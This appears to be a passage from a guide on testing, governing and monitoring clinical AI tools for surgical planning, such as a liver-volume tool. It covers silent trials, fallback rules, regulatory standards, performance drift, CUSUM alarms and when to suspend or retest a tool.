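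The surgical team has to choose the number of test cases and the number of errors it will allow before testing begins. Suppose it plans to accept a tool that makes no errors in 100 cases, sees one error, and then decides to extend the test to 157 cases and accept the tool if it makes no more. If the tool's true error rate is 3%, the chance of accepting it rises from 4.8% to 7.3%. Each further extension would give a bad tool another chance to pass.

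The protocol should also state when to stop early. Under the strictest rule, the tool fails at the first error that would have changed the plan. The team could also agree to stop at once if a report contains another patient's scan or the software leaves out a large part of a liver without a warning, even when the error would not have changed the plan.

A hundred cases without an error can't show that the tool is safe for patients outside the trial. If only 15 patients had previous liver surgery, a perfect result in that group would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 18%. Because surgeons never saw the tool's output, the trial can't test whether they would use it well or whether patients would do better. Even a 3% error rate may be too high if errors are severe and staff rarely catch them.

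Collecting 100 cases would also take more than four years, because about 24 of the 30 patients a year whom the tool covers would have a figure outside the three-point margin. The team can save time by running the fixed version on consecutive scans from earlier years, provided the scanners and settings were similar and the developer didn't train the tool on those scans. This weakens the test less than it would for a risk model, because a stored CT scan is the same image the tool would have received at the time. A shorter live trial would then test whether the right scan reaches the software and the result comes back in time.

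### Supervised use

CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) recommends following a silent trial with a small pilot before wider use. For the liver tool, the team might let surgeons see the output for the next 30 patients while staff continue to measure every liver by hand. The surgeon first records a provisional plan, then looks at the tool's figure and records any change. The surgeon gets the hand measurement before the operation, so an error in the tool's figure should not affect the patient.

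The 30-case pilot can show whether staff follow the rules, such as whether they measure by hand when the figure is within the margin. It can also show whether surgeons start using the 3D model to look for tumours, a use the team has not approved. But if the tool puts 3% of patients in the wrong group, the pilot would include about one such error, which is too few to show how well staff catch them.

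Practice cases can include more errors than routine work does. The team could mix ten wrong outlines with 40 correct ones from past patients and ask radiologists to approve or reject each. If the radiologists caught eight of the ten errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. They might also be more alert during an exercise with so many errors, so the result probably overestimates how often they would catch errors in routine work.

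The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to give users training specific to their roles. For this tool, radiologists need to practise checking the line between the two sides of the liver, and surgeons need to know which patients the tool does not cover.

### Limits, fallback and responsibility

The team should write the tool's limits as rules that staff can apply to a particular patient. For example, "If the patient has had liver surgery, measure by hand" is clearer than "Use with caution after previous surgery", which leaves staff to decide what caution means.

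A fallback is what staff do when they can't or shouldn't use the tool. It works only if enough people can still do the job without it. If only one radiologist can measure by hand, the hospital has no fallback when that radiologist is on holiday. Regular hand measurements, which the three-point margin requires anyway, help staff keep the skill.

The rules for overriding the tool should depend on how much harm a mistaken override could cause. Any member of the team should be able to reject the tool's measurement and ask for one by hand. But if the tool reports that the remnant is too small and the surgeon wants to operate anyway, a second person should measure it first, because the tool's warning may be correct.

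*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), says that hospitals often fail to make anyone clearly accountable for a particular tool. It recommends that the team introducing a tool include someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the technology, even if an outside company supplies the tool. It also recommends that a separate group oversee that team, if possible with no members in common, and that hospitals have plans for pausing or withdrawing a tool in an emergency.

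NHS Digital advises the manufacturer and the hospital to agree who will monitor the tool and who will manage changes, and the contract should record these responsibilities. For the liver tool, it could require the supplier to give 30 days' notice of an update and let the hospital keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

A contract may not settle who is liable if a patient is harmed. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that in the United States it is unclear who must validate AI models and who must pay when things go wrong.

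Finally, someone has to approve the tool. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends explicit go/no-go thresholds. The approval record should state the tool's version, its permitted use, the evidence, the date the approval expires, any objections, any unresolved hazards, and the names of the people who accepted those hazards. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of all the hospital's clinical AI tools. A surgeon could use it to check, for example, whether a tool is approved for patients with previous liver surgery.

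### Which guidance is a duty and which is advice?

No US rule requires hospitals to follow the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, which a note from the law firm Fenwick, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describes as non-binding. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and training. It is deliberately high-level and sets no pass mark for a tool. The governance playbooks that CHAI (2026) released in May add examples and baseline controls for hospitals to adapt.

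In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification covers how a hospital manages AI and does not validate individual products. A certified hospital could still use a liver tool that is wrong for its patients.

England has two standards that come closer to a legal duty. DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy and use the software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, both from 2018.

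NHS England calls the standards mandatory and includes clinical decision support in their scope. But health and care bodies are currently required by law only to "have regard to" them, which means taking them seriously and having a good reason for any departure. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow stricter standards that organisations, including IT suppliers, must comply with. NHS England says future revisions are likely to use these powers.

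Those revisions are under way, and a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026 (NHS England, *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). NHS England acknowledges that the current standards do not deal adequately with the risks of AI. A hospital can therefore follow DCB0160 and still have to work out for itself how many scans to test.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the wider system, safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and fits it into a standard pattern of argument.

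AMLAS is advisory, and both it and the NHS supplement are mainly for developers, but a hospital can use them to question a supplier. For example, NHS Digital warns that a high score may not hold for rare conditions if the data contain too few cases, so the hospital could ask how many patients in the test set had previous liver surgery. The University of York reports that AMLAS closely fits healthcare practice and that further work will support hospitals that adopt AI. Hawkins and colleagues developed AMLAS at York, so an independent assessment would carry more weight.

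| Guidance | Who should use it | What it adds for the liver tool | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI, 2025 | US healthcare organisations | Questions for the seller, local testing, monitoring | Voluntary |
| DCB0129, version 4.2 | Manufacturers | Hazard log and safety case report from the supplier | Standard in England; NHS England requires evidence of compliance in its supplier assessments |
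| DCB0160, version 3.2 | Organisations that use the software | The hospital's own risk assessment and safety case | Health and care bodies in England must have regard to it |
| AMLAS, version 1, and the NHS supplement | Mainly developers | A method for arguing that the machine-learning part is safe | Advice |

Surgeons have called for stricter conditions. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, asks whether the surgeon, hospital, manufacturer or programmer is accountable when AI contributes to harm. He wants the profession to settle this before harm occurs. The article appeared in the American College of Surgeons' *Bulletin* with a disclaimer that it is his own opinion, so it does not necessarily reflect the College's policy.

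In their letter *Beyond adoption* (2026), the surgeons Mukherjee, De Simone and Mayol argue that hospitals should not deploy surgical AI without prospective evidence that it improves decisions, complication rates and outcomes that matter to patients. They also want clear responsibilities and results reported separately for different groups of patients.

This condition would rule out routine use of most current planning tools. It is reasonable for software that recommends refusing an operation, because the recommendation itself can harm the patient. It may be too strict for a tool that measures volume. If a hospital can show that the tool makes fewer plan-changing errors than its existing method, waiting for a trial large enough to detect a difference in liver failure could leave patients with the worse measurement for years. But better measurements don't guarantee better care, as the trials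 of surrogate outcomes showed. Introducing the tool in a limited, supervised way is a compromise.

There is no strong evidence that following any of this guidance prevents harm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many studies recommending that tools have owners, reporting systems and retirement plans, but little direct evidence of how organisations put these recommendations into practice. Hospitals have more reason to trust a particular check, such as a blind measurement, than to assume that a committee makes a tool safe.

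### What if the hospital is too small to do all this?

Small hospitals can fairly object that they may lack the means to test a tool themselves. A hospital with five suitable patients a year would need 20 years to collect 100 cases, and it may have no data specialist or experienced liver radiologist. CHAI notes that community health centres have limited power to negotiate with suppliers. Joyce and colleagues warn that shortages of money and expertise could widen the gap between health systems.

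One answer is to match the effort to the harm an error could cause. Participants in NHS England's focus groups widely supported this approach, and Joint Commission and CHAI recommend it for monitoring. CHAI's risk tool considers, among other things, the consequences of a failure, the time available to correct an error, and whether the error could spread to other systems. For three planning tools, the result might be:

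| Tool | What an uncorrected error could do | Chance to correct it | Local work before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant templating | Staff prepare the wrong size | The surgeon can try other sizes during the operation | Review 20 to 30 recent plans and keep other sizes available |
| Liver volume measurement | The surgeon leaves too little liver | Mostly before the operation | Silent trial with blind measurements, shared between hospitals if necessary |
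| Model that recommends refusing surgery | The patient misses a chance of cure | The error may never come to light | Evidence from a comparative trial, a local silent trial and review of each refusal |

CHAI's tool rates human oversight as low risk if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts. That rating could make the liver tool look safer than it is, so a hospital should also ask how many errors the reviewer catches.

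Hospitals can also share the work. If five hospitals each test the same version on 20 patients using the same protocol, they have 100 cases between them. A specialist centre could do the blind measurements for all five. CHAI suggests shared services for small organisations. A supplier's DCB0129 documents can also give each hospital a starting point for its hazard log.

Pooled results can hide a problem at one hospital. Suppose five hospitals each test a tool on 20 cases and find three errors in total. The overall error rate is 3%, but if all three errors came from the same hospital, its rate is 15%, perhaps because its scanner uses different settings. The hospitals should therefore publish their separate results as well as the pooled ones.

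Even with good shared evidence, each hospital has to check what differs in its own setting. It needs to run scans from its own scanners through the whole system, confirm the software version, and make sure the screen shows the right patient and treatment history. Its staff also have to agree on the minimum remnants, practise the checks and try the fallback.

Twenty local scans are enough to find a common fault. If a scanner setting causes errors in 20% of patients, there is a 99% chance of seeing at least one error in the twenty scans. If it causes errors in only 2%, the chance is 33%, so the hospital still depends on the pooled evidence for rarer errors.

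A hospital that can't measure a liver by hand can neither check the tool nor manage without it. It could send the scan to a specialist centre for measurement. This may delay treatment by a few days, but for a patient with a borderline remnant, that is usually a smaller risk than relying on a figure the hospital can't check to operate.

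## How does a team know the tool is still safe to use?

A hospital approves a planning tool based on evidence about one version, used by particular staff on particular patients and scans. All of these can change after the tool enters use. Performance drift is a loss of accuracy or calibration that occurs because conditions no longer match those in which developers built or tested the tool.

Drift is possible but not certain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The combinations came from several fields, so the figure is not an estimate of how many surgical tools will get worse.

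### What can change after approval

| What changes | Surgical example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | More patients arrive after long courses of chemotherapy | The tool outlines their fatty livers less accurately |
| Scanners | A new CT scanner produces thinner slices | The tool fails, or draws vessels differently |
| Surgical technique | Surgeons switch from open to keyhole operations | A model fitted to open surgery overestimates wound infections |
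| Coding of records | The hospital starts to record mild pneumonia | A risk model seems to underestimate pneumonia, though patients are no sicker |
| Software version | An update shifts the line between the liver's two sides | More patients fall on the wrong side of their minimum remnant |
| Use by staff | Surgeons start to look for tumours in the 3D model | They rely on the tool for a task nobody tested |

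The Mayo Clinic has had several problems with the 17 imaging tools it monitors, some of which help with surgical planning (Cook, Klug and colleagues, *State of the AI*, 2026). One tool, which outlines arteries in the neck and brain, often failed on scans from a new type of CT scanner because the images were too large and the slices too thin. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked different, so the team found the cause only when it reviewed the year's cases together. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%, so anyone watching only the average would have missed the rise.

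Another Mayo tool stopped because someone had renamed a series of MRI images and the routing software no longer recognised it. The team noticed because the weekly number of runs had dropped to zero.

A tool can also become outdated when guidelines change, even if the tool and its patients stay the same, as *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* points out. If a new guideline raised the minimum remnant after chemotherapy from 35% to 40%, software that still used the old minimum would give wrong advice even if it measured the remnant accurately.

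### How far surgical risk models have drifted

In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained five models on British heart operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on 69,891 operations from January 2017 to March 2019. All five became worse at ranking patients by their risk of death, as measured by AUROC. The fitted trends imply that over those 27 months the AUROC fell from 0.843 to about 0.825 for the model that started best, and from 0.831 to about 0.79 for a neural network. Sharp falls in overall performance coincided with changes in the urgency and complexity of the operations, which suggests but does not prove that those changes caused the falls.

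In a larger study, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used the 2013 records of US veterans to build models similar to the ACS NSQIP calculator, then tested them on 1.57 million operations up to 2023. Accuracy and calibration worsened for all three outcomes: death, pneumonia and readmission to hospital. In a parallel test, software recalibrated each model whenever it detected worse calibration, which happened twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission.

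The readmission model needed two recalibrations in 2014, none in 2015 or 2016, and two in 2020, so an annual update would have been too slow in some years and unnecessary in others. Recalibration stabilised the calibration of the models for death and pneumonia but did not restore their accuracy. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more among Black patients than among White patients. Recalibration helped both groups but did not close the gap, which a team would miss if it looked only at overall results.

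Teams also need to monitor more than the AUROC. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested an unchanged model on 152 later patients. The AUROC was still 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58, so the predicted risks were much too extreme.

A model can score lower after launch for reasons other than drift. At the University of California, Los Angeles, a model for death after surgery had an AUROC of 0.925 in its original test and 0.87 in live use. Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, attribute most of the difference to the installed version, which used 32 inputs instead of 58 and covered only inpatients at one hospital. The fair baseline for monitoring is the installed version's performance on local patients, for example in the silent trial.

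### What to record for each case

For the invented liver tool, one patient's record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.1 |
| Inputs | CT from 3 March, scanner B, 1 mm slices; intensive chemotherapy |
| Output | Remnant of 39% |
| Clinician's correction | Radiologist moved the dividing line; remnant now 33%; reason: tool error |
| Final plan | Portal vein embolisation, then right hemihepatectomy |
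| Plan as carried out | Surgeon also removed a small tumour on the left |
| Outcome | No liver failure within 90 days; no cancer at the cut edge |

This correction changes the plan because the patient's minimum is 35%. The team has to keep both the tool's original output and the corrected one to calculate the difference later. It also needs the reason for the correction, since some corrections reflect preference or new information rather than a tool error. In knee replacement, for example, surgeons often adjust the software's default plan, and *High intra- and inter-observer reliability of planning implant size* notes that such changes can alter the implant size.

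The software should save as much of this as possible automatically. At UCLA, researchers asked clinicians to complete a voluntary three-question survey about flagged patients, and the response rate was 9.4%.

Corrections give earlier warning than deaths or repeat operations because they happen before surgery and are more common. Suppose a faulty update raises the rate of plan-changing corrections from 2% to 6%, and the errors that staff miss raise the rate of severe liver failure from 1.6% to 2.0%. An 80% chance of detecting the increase in liver failure would require about 17,000 patients before the update and another 17,000 after it. The rise in corrections would usually become clear within a few hundred cases.

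Outcomes also depend on many things besides the tool. *Early prediction of anastomotic leakage within 24 h* studied leaks where surgeons had rejoined the bowel. The leak rate was 9.8% in patients treated up to 2023 and 2.8% in the next two years, when only seven of 250 patients had leaks. Teams still need to record outcomes, because these can reveal errors that nobody corrected.

### Why fewer corrections can be a bad sign

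Suppose the liver tool makes plan-changing errors in 4% of patients and staff catch half of them, so the correction rate is 2%. If that rate later falls to 1%, the tool may have improved, or staff may be catching fewer of its errors. If the tool now makes errors in 2% of patients and staff still catch half, the share of final plans containing an error has fallen from 2% to 1%. But if the tool still makes errors in 4% of patients and staff catch only a quarter of them, that share has risen to 3%.

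Staff at a radiotherapy department in London came to edit their software's outlines of healthy organs less often. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, compared the software's outlines with the final ones for 1,255 patients. The share left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40% over 18 months. Part of the rise had good explanations, such as an update that improved one heart outline. But when the researchers excluded the three structures for which software or local practice had changed, the share still rose from 24.5% to at least 40%. Staff said they had stopped making edits that would not affect treatment. Mason and colleagues think the cause was probably a mixture of deliberate change and automation bias, but they could not separate the two with their data.

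*ESR Essentials*, a European guide for radiologists, recommends tracking how long staff spend adjusting the tool's outlines. If outlines from the same version of the tool appear to match the final ones more closely while staff spend less time adjusting them, automation bias may be the reason.

A better test is to have someone measure a random sample of cases by hand without seeing the tool's output. If these measurements show the same error rate as before, the tool has not improved and staff are checking less well. The team should also avoid reading too much into a short period without corrections. If staff are expected to correct 2% of cases, there is a 13% chance of seeing no corrections in 100 cases even if nothing has changed.

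### How many corrections should raise an alarm?

At a rate of 2%, a team should expect about four plan-changing corrections in 200 cases. If cases are independent, the chance of ten or more is

P(X ≥ 10) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁹ C(200, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0075

or about 0.7%. Ten corrections are therefore a good reason to investigate, though they do not show whether the tool, the scans or the staff have changed. Fewer than ten is weak reassurance. If the true rate had doubled to 4%, the team would still see fewer than ten 72% of the time.

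The expected rate should come from the hospital's own cases after staff have learned to use the tool. *B-onic Platform* reports that surgeons using one planning system departed from the digital plan in 11 of 308 operations (3.6%), but the rate settled below 3% after the first 50. Including those early cases in the baseline would make later problems harder to notice.

The 0.7% chance of a false alarm applies to one test of 200 cases. If the team repeats the test on 12 separate batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8.6%. With a limit of eight corrections, which has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance over 12 batches would be about 45%. Waiting for each batch to finish also delays the response to a sudden fault.

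A sequential method lets the team check after every case while controlling how often false alarms occur. The usual choice is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up small departures from the expected rate until the total crosses a limit. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, CUSUM is better suited to small, gradual changes than methods that compare one time window with another.

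A simple version for the liver tool keeps a score that starts at zero. Each plan-changing correction adds 25 points, and each case without one subtracts 1 point, though the score never goes below zero. A score above 75 triggers an alarm, and the team investigates. Four corrections within 28 cases are enough to trigger it. The table shows how long an alarm takes on average.

| True rate of plan-changing corrections | Average number of cases until an alarm |
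|---|---|
| 2% (as expected) | about 2,200 |
| 4% | about 260 |
| 6% | about 110 |

A hospital that plans 1,000 knee replacements a year with a similar tool would detect a rise to 6% in about six weeks, and would have a false alarm about every two years. A hospital that uses the liver tool for 30 patients a year would take nearly four years to detect the rise, so it should review every plan-changing correction individually and share a chart with other hospitals that use the same version.

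Teams can also apply CUSUM to the tool's output without waiting for anyone to check it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* did this for chest X-ray software, tracking whether each program reported a finding more or less often than expected. The method adjusted only for age and sex, so other changes in the patients could also set off an alarm.

### When successful prevention looks like a bad prediction

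Risk models also have the problem that when a team prevents a complication the model correctly warned about, the warning looks wrong. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) was an early description of this problem.

In the earlier example of 1,000 surgical patients, a well-calibrated model predicts a 25% risk of complications for 200 of them. Without extra care, 50 of the 200 would have a complication. The hospital gives intensive-care beds to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, which prevents 20 of those complications. The team now sees 30 complications, a rate of 15% instead of the predicted 25%, and wrongly concludes that the model overestimates risk.

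If the team then recalibrates the model, these patients' predicted risk falls to 15%. This is no longer above the threshold, so they lose their beds and the 20 complications return. Wingert and colleagues warn of this danger.

To avoid it, the team has to record which patients received extra care because of a prediction and estimate what would have happened without that care. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, preprint, June 2026) shows how to correct the observed rate among flagged patients. In the example, adding the prevented complications to the observed ones gives (30 + 20)/200 = 25%, so the model is still well calibrated.

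It is hard to know how many complications the care prevented. If it prevented 40%, 50 patients would have had a complication without it. If it prevented only 20%, the number would have been 37 or 38, and the model really does overestimate the risk. The correction worked well in the preprint's simulations, but these assumed that researchers knew the effect of treatment or could estimate it from the records. A randomised trial would give the best estimate of that effect.

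A hospital could instead hide the output for a random sample of patients, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this may deprive them of useful care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes a CUSUM that can use only patients who received standard care. The method works if the recorded data account for the differences between treated and untreated patients, or if those differences stay constant over time, but it has less statistical power when clinicians treat nearly everyone at high risk.

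A simpler check is to track complications among patients the model did not flag. If the model affects care only through its flags, it should not change these patients' complication rate. In the example, 55 of the 800 unflagged patients have a complication. If that number rose to 90, successful prevention could not explain the increase, but sicker patients or a shortage of beds might.

### When to investigate, restrict, suspend or retest

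The team should agree on its responses in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate them during a busy week. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for stopping. For the liver tool, they might be:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The CUSUM score exceeds 75, or corrections fall without a known reason | Investigate: review recent cases and measure a random sample blind |
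| Errors cluster in one scanner or group of patients | Restrict: measure those patients by hand |
| The report shows another patient's scan, the software omits a large part of a liver without warning, or the version is unknown | Suspend at once, even after a single case |
| The supplier updates the software, or the hospital changes its scanner or scanning protocol | Retest before using the tool under the new conditions |

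After suspending the tool, the team can use the case records to find every patient whose plan came from the faulty version and who has not yet had surgery, and measure their livers again. Before returning the tool to use, the team should know the cause of the fault, test the repair and have the person responsible reapprove the tool. If the previous version was sound, going back to it may be the quickest solution.

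To retest the tool, the team can run the old and new versions on the same 100 stored scans and measure by hand those for which the versions give different results about the patient's minimum. This finds new errors with little manual work but misses any that both versions share, so the team should measure some of the other scans too. A new scanner needs its own test scans. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, researchers repeated the full accuracy test after changes to the model's structure but not after corrections to the code. Skipping the test after code corrections is risky for surgical planning, because a small change in how software reads slice thickness could alter every volume it reports.

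The team should find out what changed before retraining or recalibrating the tool. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes a shift in overall risk, which a new baseline can correct, from a change in how much each risk factor matters, which requires a refitted model. If the cause is a new way of coding pneumonia, the hospital may need to correct its records instead of changing the model.

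When an error may have harmed a patient, or nearly did, staff should save the scan, the output and the version number before anyone reruns or updates the software. They should report the error through the hospital's incident system and to the manufacturer. US hospitals must report any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to within ten working days. They must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. In the United Kingdom, staff can report to the regulator through the Yellow Card scheme. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that people report few problems with devices, so these reports cannot replace monitoring.

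A team with no other way to plan the next operation will hesitate to suspend a tool. When the Mayo Clinic's artery tool failed, specialists outlined the vessels themselves, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. On some scans, the software ran for more than an hour before failing, so waiting for it took longer than doing the work by hand. A hospital should limit how long staff wait for the tool and allow for the extra work in its schedule. At 20 cases a week, an extra 25 minutes each would add about eight hours of work.

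The staff also need to stay able to do the work without the tool. Mason and colleagues' department still requires new staff to learn manual outlining before they use the software. For the liver tool, the hospital can rotate the blind measurements among everyone who might have to take over.
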